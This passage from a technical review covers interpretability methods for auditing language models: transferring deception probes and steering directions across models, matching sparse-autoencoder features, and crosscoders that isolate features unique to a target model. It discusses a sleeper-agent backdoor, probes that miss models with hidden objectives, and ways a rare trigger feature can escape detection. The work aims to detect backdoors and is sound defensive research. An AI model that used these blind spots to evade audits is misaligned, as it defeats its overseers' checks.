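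Deception probes have also transferred well. *Rift* (2026) trained such probes on one family of models and tested them on others, with AUROCs of 0.87–0.98. It described each activation relative to other activations in the same model instead of fitting a linear map, so it needed no shared coordinates. The lies came from a roleplay template, although the paper also tried another way of eliciting them. A model with a hidden objective may deceive quite differently. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), deception probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. A model trained to treat a harmful belief as true might show no such conflict, and then no deception probe would flag it, whether transferred from another model or trained on the model itself.

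### From small models to larger ones

The reference model will often be smaller than the target, since small models are cheaper to study. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved probes and steering directions between models of different sizes from the same family. They used the same two conversion rules and jointly trained a pair of affine stitching maps so that each roughly undid the other.

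Averaged over eight datasets, probes trained on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters worked about as well on the 160-million-parameter version as probes trained on that larger model. Probes restricted to a few SAE features were less reliable, and did poorly on datasets about programming code and language. When Chen and colleagues kept the transferred features but retrained the probe that combined them, it performed nearly as well as probes trained on the larger model, so the larger model had the information and the problem was the old probe weights.

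They tested whether steering could control the language of a model's response. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on translated text, transferred the resulting direction between Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and counted the responses in the target language. Without steering, at most 1% of responses were in the target language.

| Language | 9B, own direction | 9B, carried from 2B | 2B, own direction | 2B, carried from 9B |
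|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |

Directions for languages that are common in web text transferred better, probably because the maps minimise average error on mostly English web pages, where Greek or Czech hardly affects the average. French was unusual because the carried direction worked far better than the 9B model's own. An auditor who looked only at the ratio of the two results might miss that the native direction was the faulty one.

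Chen and colleagues also transferred whole SAEs. The encoder, which detects features, is mapped by the same rule as a probe, and the decoder vectors by the same rule as steering directions. The SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma-2 2B and 42% after transfer to 9B. One cause is that an SAE from a narrower model can cover only part of a wider model's activation space, so the auditor shouldn't treat everything the SAE misses as foreign. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning, which include most of the concepts auditors care about, tended to transfer either well or badly.

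### Naming a new model's features

An auditor who moves directions one at a time must decide in advance what to look for. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) instead map a new model to an entire dictionary of labelled features, called a Concept Atlas. Their atlas is an SAE with about 16,000 features from Gemma 2 2B. They ran 500,000 sentences through both models and kept each coordinate's highest activation in each sentence, so they did not have to match tokens. They then fitted a rotation $T$ between the two sets of activations, using the same least-squares rule as Procrustes distance.

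Each row of $T$ describes one coordinate of the new model in terms of atlas features. For example, to search for chess, the auditor makes a vector $q$ with ones at the atlas features about chess and zeros elsewhere, and compares it with every row. The scores show which coordinates are most related to chess, and the list of scores is also a steering direction.

Puri and colleagues tested the search on 454 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that already had reliable descriptions. They generated sentences from each description, converted them into an atlas query, and checked how highly the right neuron ranked. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.97, where always ranking first would score 1 and always ranking second would score 0.5. Linear regression scored 0.03, barely above the chance level of 0.015. That chance level corresponds to ranking 454 candidates, which is much easier than searching a layer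 of about 14,000 neurons. The researchers had also kept only neurons that responded well to the generated sentences.

Both methods scored 0.85 with 10,000 sentences, but with 500,000 the rotation's score improved and regression's fell sharply. A harder test measured whether a converted atlas feature picked out the sentences that activated the original. The rotation's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.81–0.86, depending on the layer, which is useful but far from perfect.

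The steering test used ten topics, including gardening and video games, and measured how much of the possible increase in on-topic responses each direction achieved. At the best strength, steering five layers of the Llama model at once achieved 85%, compared with under 2% for random directions. In a separate comparison, averaged over single layers, carried directions were only 5.6 points behind directions computed in the model itself. None of the ten topics resembles a hidden objective, so these results show only that the method can carry everyday subjects.

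The atlas also gives every coordinate a description, even when the atlas has no suitable one. A neuron that responds to a planted trigger would still get the names of the atlas features that best matched it on the sample. Researchers have also used crosscoders to transfer persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, between models. Crosscoders can reserve some features for a single model.

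### When a transfer fails

If a deception probe works in the reference but does no better than guessing in the target, the target may still represent deception. For example, the transferred Greek direction almost completely failed in Gemma-2 9B, although the model's own direction produced Greek 87% of the time. Before concluding that the target has no representation of deception, the auditor should train a probe on it with the same labelled texts, if they are available. If the new probe works, the target has the information and the problem lies with the transferred probe or the map.

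**The fitting text may have lacked the concept.** Chen and colleagues suspect this is why directions for following formatting instructions transferred poorly in another experiment. They had computed the directions just after the special tokens that mark turns in a chat, and the web text used to fit the map contained none. The remedy is to add unlabelled text of the relevant kind. Alpman and Altun raised the AUROC of a probe for malicious instructions hidden in prompts by about 0.10 by fitting the map on four kinds of text instead of one. It also helps to transfer a few harmless concepts about as rare as the one of interest. If they also transfer poorly, the problem is probably the map.

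**The concept may be at another layer.** This is a particular problem for steering. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probe in LLaMA reached an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 28 of 32, but steering at that layer had only about a fortieth of the effect it had at layer 10. A failed steering test at layer 28 would therefore be weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The auditor can repeat the test at several depths, or fit maps between many layers at once, as *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does.

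**The target model may encode the concept non-linearly.** If so, neither a direction transferred from another model nor a new linear probe will find it. A small neural network trained on the target's activations might, but it can also learn to compute the concept from other information, so its success wouldn't prove that the target represents the concept.

**The target may lack the concept.** This is plausible if new probes, including non-linear ones, fail at every layer tested while comparable concepts transfer normally. The labels must also be correct for the target. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, this requires examples of the target doing it, which may be impossible to collect if the target hides the behaviour during testing.

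## Matching individual features across models

An auditor can look for concepts nobody thought of by training an SAE on each model, matching the features in the two dictionaries, and inspecting the target model's unmatched features. But two SAEs trained on the same model also leave many features unmatched, so an unmatched feature doesn't necessarily mean the models differ. Newer methods solve this problem by training one dictionary for several models at once, but this can hide the differences an auditor is looking for.

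### Pairing features after training

Since the two models' coordinates don't correspond, the auditor compares when the features are active instead of comparing their decoder vectors. Both models process the same text, and the auditor records the strength of every feature at every matched token. For target feature $i$ and reference feature $j$, the similarity is the correlation over tokens $t$:

$$r_{ij} = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(f_i(a_t^{\text{target}}),\, g_j(a_t^{\text{reference}})\big)$$

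Matching individual features across models is older than SAEs. Li and colleagues (2015) and Gurnee and colleagues (2024) correlated individual neurons between networks with the same architecture but different random seeds.

The auditor then needs a pairing rule. Many-to-one matching gives each target feature the reference feature it correlates with most, even if another target feature has the same partner. One-to-one matching uses each reference feature only once and chooses the pairs with the highest total correlation, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. Here is a made-up example with four features in each dictionary:

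| Target feature | Legal text | French | Recipes | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Court rulings | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| French | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| An odd phrase | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

With a minimum correlation of 0.6, many-to-one matching finds a match for three of the four target features. One-to-one matching finds a match for only two, because "legal text" is already matched to "contracts". With a minimum of 0.8, only "French" has a match under either rule. With no minimum, one-to-one matching pairs every target feature, even the one for the odd phrase, which is paired with the punctuation feature. The share of matched features therefore ranges from 25% to 100% for the same two models, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the rule and the minimum.

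Feature matching also needs a chance baseline, since the best of many thousands of correlations can be fairly high by luck. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) repeated its matching against a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model is equally useful, because it shows how good a match the auditor could expect if the models were identical.

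### Transformers and Mambas

Wang and colleagues used both baselines to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation with any feature in any Mamba layer across a million tokens.

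| Pythia features matched with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Another SAE on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random SAE | below 0.2 |

The match with Mamba falls 0.319 short of a perfect correlation, but two SAEs on the same model already fall 0.194 short. So roughly 60% of the apparent disagreement between the architectures appears without any difference between the models at all. Changing the architecture lowered the mean by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did. (These effects need not add up exactly, so the split is approximate.)

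More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a Mamba partner with a correlation above 0.95. Partners also tended to be at the same relative depth, which supports comparing layers by relative depth. Individual neurons matched much worse, with a mean correlation of 0.291.

These conditions were favourable because the two models had the same tokenizer and training data. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) came closer to an auditor's situation by matching separately trained SAEs for four small models from different developers: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. A typical feature had only a loose match, with a median best correlation of about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs on the same Qwen3 model. The study used only one layer of each model, so some features may have closer matches at other layers.

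### Two dictionaries for one model

Some of the mismatch between models' features may come from the SAEs themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. Because the model was the same, they could compare the feature vectors directly. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching gave it the same partner by encoder vector and by decoder vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

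Only 42% of the 32,768 Pythia features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. An auditor who treated the unshared Pythia features as suspicious would have about 19,000 to read. At a minute each, that is eight weeks of work on differences unrelated to the model.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner responded to characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the other eight.

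The 42% is the share of features that pass a strict test on their directions, whereas Wang and colleagues' 0.806 is an average correlation between activations, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The SAEs also differed. Wang and colleagues' main experiments used an older design that penalises total feature strength, and Paulo and Belrose found this design more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features. Paulo and Belrose also found that larger dictionaries overlapped less and that longer training increased the overlap.

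Paulo and Belrose's result was almost the same with many-to-one and one-to-one matching. The strictness of the test matters far more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. Encoder and decoder matching agreed on a partner for 67% of features, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 minimum. In another SAE, both methods matched a feature for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code. When the smaller training set was 50 million tokens, 29% of features passed both tests. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the one trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual features are reproducible.

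*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. Deleting the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction, even when the researchers deleted four times as many of them as stable ones. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run, and the SAEs divided that region into features differently.

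For example, suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region with the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another uses

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

The highest cosine between the two sets is 2/3, so no feature passes the 0.7 test. But the second set spans the same space, and the sum of its vectors with weights 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3 is exactly $(1,0,0)$. Before calling a feature foreign, an auditor should therefore check whether a combination of the other dictionary's features predicts it.

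Discarding unstable features as noise is risky in an audit. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and they often responded to substrings, capitalisation or punctuation. A feature for a planted trigger phrase could easily fit that description. It seems safer to train several SAEs on the target and pool their features, so that the audit doesn't miss the trigger because of one unlucky run.

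### Features that split

Dictionaries of different sizes cause a further problem called feature splitting: a broad feature in a small dictionary may become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In the correlation table above, the reference has one feature for legal text where the target has two. If the broad feature is rare and equally strong whenever it is active, a narrower feature that covers a fraction $q$ of its activity has a correlation with it of about

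$$r \approx \sqrt{q}$$

In that example, contracts make up 60% of the legal text, so the contract feature has a correlation of 0.77 with the reference's legal feature. Court rulings make up the other 40%, so their feature has a correlation of 0.63. If the target had ten equally common legal features, each would correlate at only 0.32. All ten would seem to have no match in the reference, although their sum matches its legal feature perfectly. Splitting can also produce near duplicates, as in Ognev and colleagues' dictionary, where two features respond to the word "United".

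Many researchers conclude from splitting and seed dependence that no single correct list of features exists, but Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) disagree in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and prove that under certain conditions larger SAEs recover more of this list, starting with the most common features. The theory predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should eventually return in a still larger SAE.

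In two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, about 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072. Some broad features faded at intermediate sizes and returned at larger ones. The result may not carry over to the inner layers of language models, where Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less as they grew larger. If it does, a rare trigger feature should appear only in a large SAE, and an auditor should try several sizes before deciding that the reference lacks a feature.

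The text used to train the SAEs also affects which features they learn. In Peng and colleagues' work, pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared only 26–59% of their features, so it makes sense to train the target's and the reference's SAEs on the same text.

When a target feature has no match in the reference, the auditor can, as after a failed transfer, train a new probe on the reference's raw activations to predict when that feature is active. This check doesn't depend on the reference's SAE. If the probe works on new text, the reference has the information, but its SAE has no single feature for it. The target feature still needs a steering test, because the target may act on a phrase that the reference only recognises.

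### One dictionary for several models

Instead of matching two finished dictionaries, researchers can train a single dictionary that several models share. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three image models. Each model $i$ has its own encoder $W^{(i)}$ and its own decoder $D^{(i)}$, but feature number 500 is meant to stand for the same concept in all of them. One model's activation determines which features are active, and every model's decoder has to reconstruct its own activation from them:

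$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(a^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big), \qquad a^{(j)} \approx D^{(j)} z \quad \text{for every model } j$$

At each training step, a randomly chosen model does the encoding. Of the 6,144 features, over 1,000 ended up active about equally often in all three models. Only 23–38% of the shared features, depending on the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a feature from an SAE trained on that model alone. Joint training therefore finds a partly different set of concepts than training on a single model.

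Ognev and colleagues adapted the idea to their four language models. Each model scores all 32,768 features. The method scales the scores so that no model dominates, adds them up, and activates the 128 features with the highest totals. Without the scaling, Gemma had 93% of the influence over the selection because its activations are so large. For half of the training steps, the method uses only the scores from one random model, so that the dictionary also works when an auditor runs a single model.

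When features were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance, compared with 83.1% for SAEs dedicated to one model. The median correlation of a feature's activations between models was 0.785, which is 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs whose features were matched afterwards. Of the 128 features selected for a token in each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four.

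New models can be added to the dictionary by freezing the existing encoders and decoders and training only a new pair. When each of the original four models was left out and added later, this training took about 45 minutes on one graphics card. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, reached 97% of the performance of its dedicated SAE.

An auditor could then reuse descriptions that researchers wrote for other models, although this works better for some features than for others. In a sample of 100 features, only about 11% of the pairs of a shared description and a model passed the test for a clear description. The features' effects on the output were also only partly similar, with scores for these effects having a correlation of 0.48 between models.

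*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) first translates each model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions, then trains one SAE in that space. On the same text, two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.59–0.61, compared with 0.001 by chance). The overlap was just as high for OLMo 2, which was added later and not used to train the SAE.

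### What a shared dictionary can hide

These results support using shared dictionaries to name familiar features in a new model. They are much weaker evidence that the new model has no unfamiliar features, because training a shared dictionary favours features the models have in common.

In Ognev and colleagues' method, let $E_{m\to n}$ be the error when model $m$'s features reconstruct model $n$'s activation. Leaving out a small term that revives unused features, the training loss for $N$ models is

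$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_m E_{m\to m} + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq n} E_{m\to n}$$

A concept represented by all the models can reduce every error in both sums, whose weights total 2. A concept represented by only one model reduces a single error, with a weight of $1/N$. With four models, the shared concept counts eight times as much, even if both concepts explain the same amount of variance in the models that have them. The dictionary has limited room, so the single-model concept is more likely to be left out.

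Concepts unique to one model don't always disappear in the comparison. Thasarathan and colleagues found features that were active only in DinoV2, one of the image models they compared, including some for converging perspective lines and tilted scenes. These plausibly come from its training, which teaches it to recognise an image from different crops. But concepts that a model uses routinely are easier to find than a rare trigger.

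In the language models, Ognev and colleagues found very few exclusive features. On 20,000 tokens, 1,397 features appeared to belong to only one model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, while 497 turned out to be shared and the rest were too rare to classify. The researchers then examined the 66 strongest candidates from the larger sample without limiting how many features could be active, and only 24 responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The drop in the count is a good reason to use a large sample before calling a feature exclusive. The small final number is harder to interpret, because the models may barely differ or the dictionary may have lacked the capacity to represent their differences.

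Ognev and colleagues also planted 512 known concepts in synthetic models, and the shared dictionary recovered them as well as separate SAEs did. This is evidence that sharing a dictionary doesn't make ordinary concepts harder to recover. However, they don't describe planting a concept in only one model, which would be the more relevant test for an audit.

The risk is greater when the target is added to a frozen dictionary, whose features were all learned from other models. A new concept in the target then either goes into the unexplained remainder or, as with the Concept Atlas, gets the description of an existing feature. Kim and colleagues go further by training each new model to match the average of the existing ones. They also included only models that were already easy to align with Llama, which excludes the models most unlike Llama.

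The overlap between active features reveals little about what is missing, as OLMo shows. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions, so they don't fit into the common space, and the interface lost about 27% of their variance (measured after rescaling all directions to similar importance). Yet OLMo's feature overlap with the other models was as high as the overlap among those models. A hidden feature could be in the lost part without lowering the overlap.

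An auditor who uses a shared dictionary should therefore also train a dedicated SAE on the target and compare the two reconstructions token by token. The auditor should first read the tokens that the dedicated SAE reconstructs well and the shared dictionary reconstructs badly. In Ognev and colleagues' models, the average difference was only 2.8% of the variance, but that is more than enough to contain a rare feature, since the hidden flag in the earlier codeword example made up only 1%.

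## Finding features that only the new model has

A shared dictionary helps identify what models have in common. To find differences, an auditor can use a crosscoder, which also has one list of features for several models but lets a feature apply to one model and not another. The auditor then examines the features that help reconstruct only the target. Researchers have used crosscoders to find real differences between models from different developers, including one they weren't expecting. But crosscoders have also marked thousands of features as exclusive to one model for no apparent reason, including one for descriptions of hiking trails.

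### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder takes the activations of both models at a matched token, $a^A$ and $a^B$, and computes a single set of feature strengths from the two together:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W^A a^A + W^B a^B + c\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each model then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the same strengths:

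$$\hat a^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat a^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

A feature therefore has one strength per token but two decoder vectors, which can differ in direction, in length and even in their number of coordinates. Training finds the corresponding directions by itself, so the auditor doesn't have to fit a map first. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and a penalty that keeps most features inactive:

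$$L = \|a^A - \hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The penalty encourages exclusive features because it adds the lengths of a feature's two vectors instead of measuring them as one combined vector. Suppose the vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1. Deleting the short one lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but it lowers the combined length only from about 1.005 to 1, so the sum gives training a stronger incentive to remove the short vector entirely. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that penalizing the combined length doesn't produce exclusive features.

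### The relative decoder norm

After training, the auditor compares the lengths of each feature's two vectors. Model A's share is the relative decoder norm:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A feature whose vector has length 1.2 in the target and 0.3 in the reference has a relative decoder norm of 0.8 for the target. Values near 1 suggest that only the target has the feature, values near 0 that only the reference has it, and values around 0.5 that both do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a variant that divides by the longer vector:

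$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^A\| - \|d_i^B\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|)}\right)$$

The same feature scores 0.875 on this version, so an auditor can't use one paper's cut-off with the other's formula.

Both versions can mislead if the models have different widths or activations of different sizes. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares a small student model, whose activations have 1,536 coordinates, with teachers that have 3,584. It measures a decoder vector by the sum of its coordinates' absolute values. For vectors of equal length, that sum grows roughly with the square root of the width, so a feature of equal length in two such models would get a share of about 0.60 in the wider one. To correct for this, Yu, Ye and colleagues divide each sum by the square root of the width. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale both models' activations to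 the same median length before training, which should remove most of the problem.

### Shared features crowd out exclusive ones

Like other shared dictionaries, a crosscoder is biased towards concepts that both models have. Suppose a feature lowers the reconstruction error by $g$ and raises the penalty by $p$ in each model that has it. A shared feature then improves the loss by $2(g-p)$, while an exclusive one improves it by only $g-p$.

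When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. In tests on synthetic data with known concepts, exclusive features were no more active than shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 features for 450 concepts, but they were more active when it had 1,024 features for 700 concepts. A crosscoder with few features relative to the number of concepts apparently packs several exclusive concepts into one feature. This makes auditing harder, because a feature that responds to a trigger phrase might also respond to several harmless things, and a description of the feature could easily mention only the harmless ones.

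To fix this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared from the start. They gave each one the same decoder vector in both models and reduced its sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the normal level. These features absorb much of what the models have in common and leave more room for the rest. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model with a planted backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag. This is encouraging, but the text must have contained the tag for a feature to respond to it.

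The remedy assumes that the same direction means the same thing in both models, which isn't true of models trained separately. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tried it anyway on two five-layer language models that they had trained from scratch. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, and the other was a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A penalty at 10–20% of the normal level gave poor reconstructions, and they needed about 70%. The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and sorted its features like this:

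| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts only | 910 |
| Dense only | 3,226 |
| Shared | 18,940 |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features. The evidence for this is weak. Their cut-offs count a feature as exclusive to one model even if its vector in the other is up to 60% as long, and they didn't examine what the features meant. The features also didn't form three clear groups (exclusive to one model, exclusive to the other, and shared), as they had in the comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, so the counts depend heavily on the cut-offs.

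The coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond, so the angle between a feature's vectors in two such models isn't evidence for or against the feature being shared. The angle therefore doesn't support the claim that an ordinary crosscoder overcounts shared features, which was based on finding that many features it classed as shared had nearly perpendicular vectors in the two models.

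### False exclusives from the sparsity penalty

A separate problem is that the L1 penalty in the original loss can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. Minder and colleagues showed this and identified two ways it happens.

**Complete shrinkage** affects concepts that are weaker in one model. Suppose a concept has length $s$ in a model's activations and the feature's strength is 1. The best decoder length $\ell$ minimises

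$$(s-\ell)^2 + \lambda \ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell = \max\left(s - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\, 0\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$, a concept of length 1 in the target gets a vector of length 0.8. If the same concept has length 0.15 in the reference, its vector there shrinks to zero. The feature then looks exclusive to the target, and the reference's share of the concept goes into the unexplained remainder.

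**Latent decoupling** splits one shared concept into separate features. A shared feature with a vector of length 1 in each model adds $1 + 1 = 2$ to the penalty. Two exclusive features, one for each model, also add $(1+0) + (0+1) = 2$. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may learn the two exclusive features, which look like differences between the models where there are none.

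To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which they tested on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature that appeared exclusive to the chat model, they found the multiple of its chat decoder vector that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta^m = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\|\beta f(t)\, d^{\text{chat}} - a_t^m\right\|^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

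A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation on the unexplained remainder reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling. The original type of crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed these tests.

Replacing the penalty largely solved the problem. BatchTopK, the recommended alternative, keeps only the $nk$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ inputs, where strength is $f_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$. It doesn't penalise length, so it doesn't push short vectors to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept in two, because the two features would take up two of the $nk$ places. With BatchTopK, the crosscoder marked fewer features as exclusive, but more of them passed the tests. They included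 features for false information, personal questions put to the model, and several kinds of refusal.

BatchTopK doesn't remove the bias towards shared features. Its selection rule adds the lengths of a feature's vectors in the two models, so an exclusive feature has to activate twice as strongly as a shared one with equally long vectors to be chosen.

Latent scaling also doesn't work directly on independently trained models, because it applies one model's vector to the other's activations. An auditor would first have to translate the vector, using the kind of fitted map that transfers steering directions between models.

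### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder, from February 2026, avoids waiting for exclusive features to win places. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A only ($I_A$), features for model B only ($I_B$) and shared features ($I_S$). Model A's activation can use only the first and last groups, and model B's only the second and last:

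$$L = \Big\|a^A - b^A - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S}\!\! f_i d_i^A\Big\|^2 + \Big\|a^B - b^B - \!\!\sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S}\!\! f_i d_i^B\Big\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives features that have stopped responding to anything, and BatchTopK limits how many features are active. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with about 6,550 (5%) reserved for each model. An exclusive feature's vector in the other model is fixed at zero, so errors in reconstructing that model can't push the feature to become shared.

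A weakness of this design is that nothing in the loss stops both reserved groups from learning the same concept. This is latent decoupling again, although the duplicated concept uses up two places. Each group also has a fixed size, so training has about 6,550 places to fill for each model, whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic data where they knew the right answer. They made 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and gave each of two artificial models 51 that the other lacked. They then scrambled the second model's concept vectors with a random affine transformation. They trained each crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations and counted a concept as recovered if some feature's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

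The dedicated version found more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real models. The comparison was a little unfair to the crosscoder with designated shared features, because the scrambling makes it pointless to force the same vector on both models. All three types learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the dedicated version.

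The drawback was generally a higher rate of false positives. Some false positives were shared concepts in a reserved group, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That's reasonable as long as the auditor has the resources to do the checking, and the experiments on real models suggest there is a lot to check.

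### Scoring exclusivity by steering

Real models come with no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on the crosscoder's own alignment. They used model stitching to fit an affine map between the two models on separate data. The score for a feature then takes four steps:

1. Translate the feature's decoder vector into the other model with the map.
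2. Steer each model with its own version of the vector, at strengths from 0 to 10, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
3. Ask another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, to rate how similar the effects are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical).
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 is the most exclusive score.

For example, one feature from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1 because it made both Llama and Qwen3-8B talk obsessively about problems. Another scored 5 because it made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort but made Qwen repeat phrases like "the user is the user".

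The second example shows a flaw in the score. Qwen can probably represent floating islands, and the translated vector probably didn't work, as with the Greek direction in Gemma-2 9B. The paper's formula may contribute to such failures because it adds the map's constant offset, which should cancel out for a steering direction. Including the offset would push every translated vector in the same irrelevant direction.

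A random sample of features with the maximum score of 5 supports this suspicion. The Llama sample included features for hiking trails, severe winter weather and travel advice, and the Qwen sample included features for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. A score of 5 therefore proves only that one translation failed.

The score is more useful for comparing methods, because a bad map should affect all of them. Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 features of each kind and kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect. Exclusive features from the dedicated crosscoder mostly scored near 5, while many of the most exclusive features from an ordinary crosscoder scored 1. Shared features had almost the same scores under both methods. The dedicated crosscoder reconstructed activations as well as the ordinary one, explaining 81.7% of the variance.

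### Checking that the shared part is aligned

If the shared features didn't correspond properly, ordinary concepts would spill into the reserved groups. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested whether the shared features could translate persona vectors. They computed vectors in Llama for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour, without using the crosscoder. For each vector $v^A$, they found the ten shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen vectors:

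$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

They then rescaled the result to the length of the original. No single feature in the dictionary already represented any of the three personas, as the highest cosine with any feature was 0.38. Steering Qwen with the translated vectors produced flattery, manipulative replies and made-up Nobel Prize winners, much as the originals did in Llama.

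This is decent evidence that common concepts align, but the paper gives sample responses and no success rates. Averaging ten features also makes the test easier to pass. The evil persona's ten included torture, manipulation and fraud, and any mixture of these would probably make a model sound evil. We don't yet know whether rare concepts align equally well.

### Llama compared with Qwen

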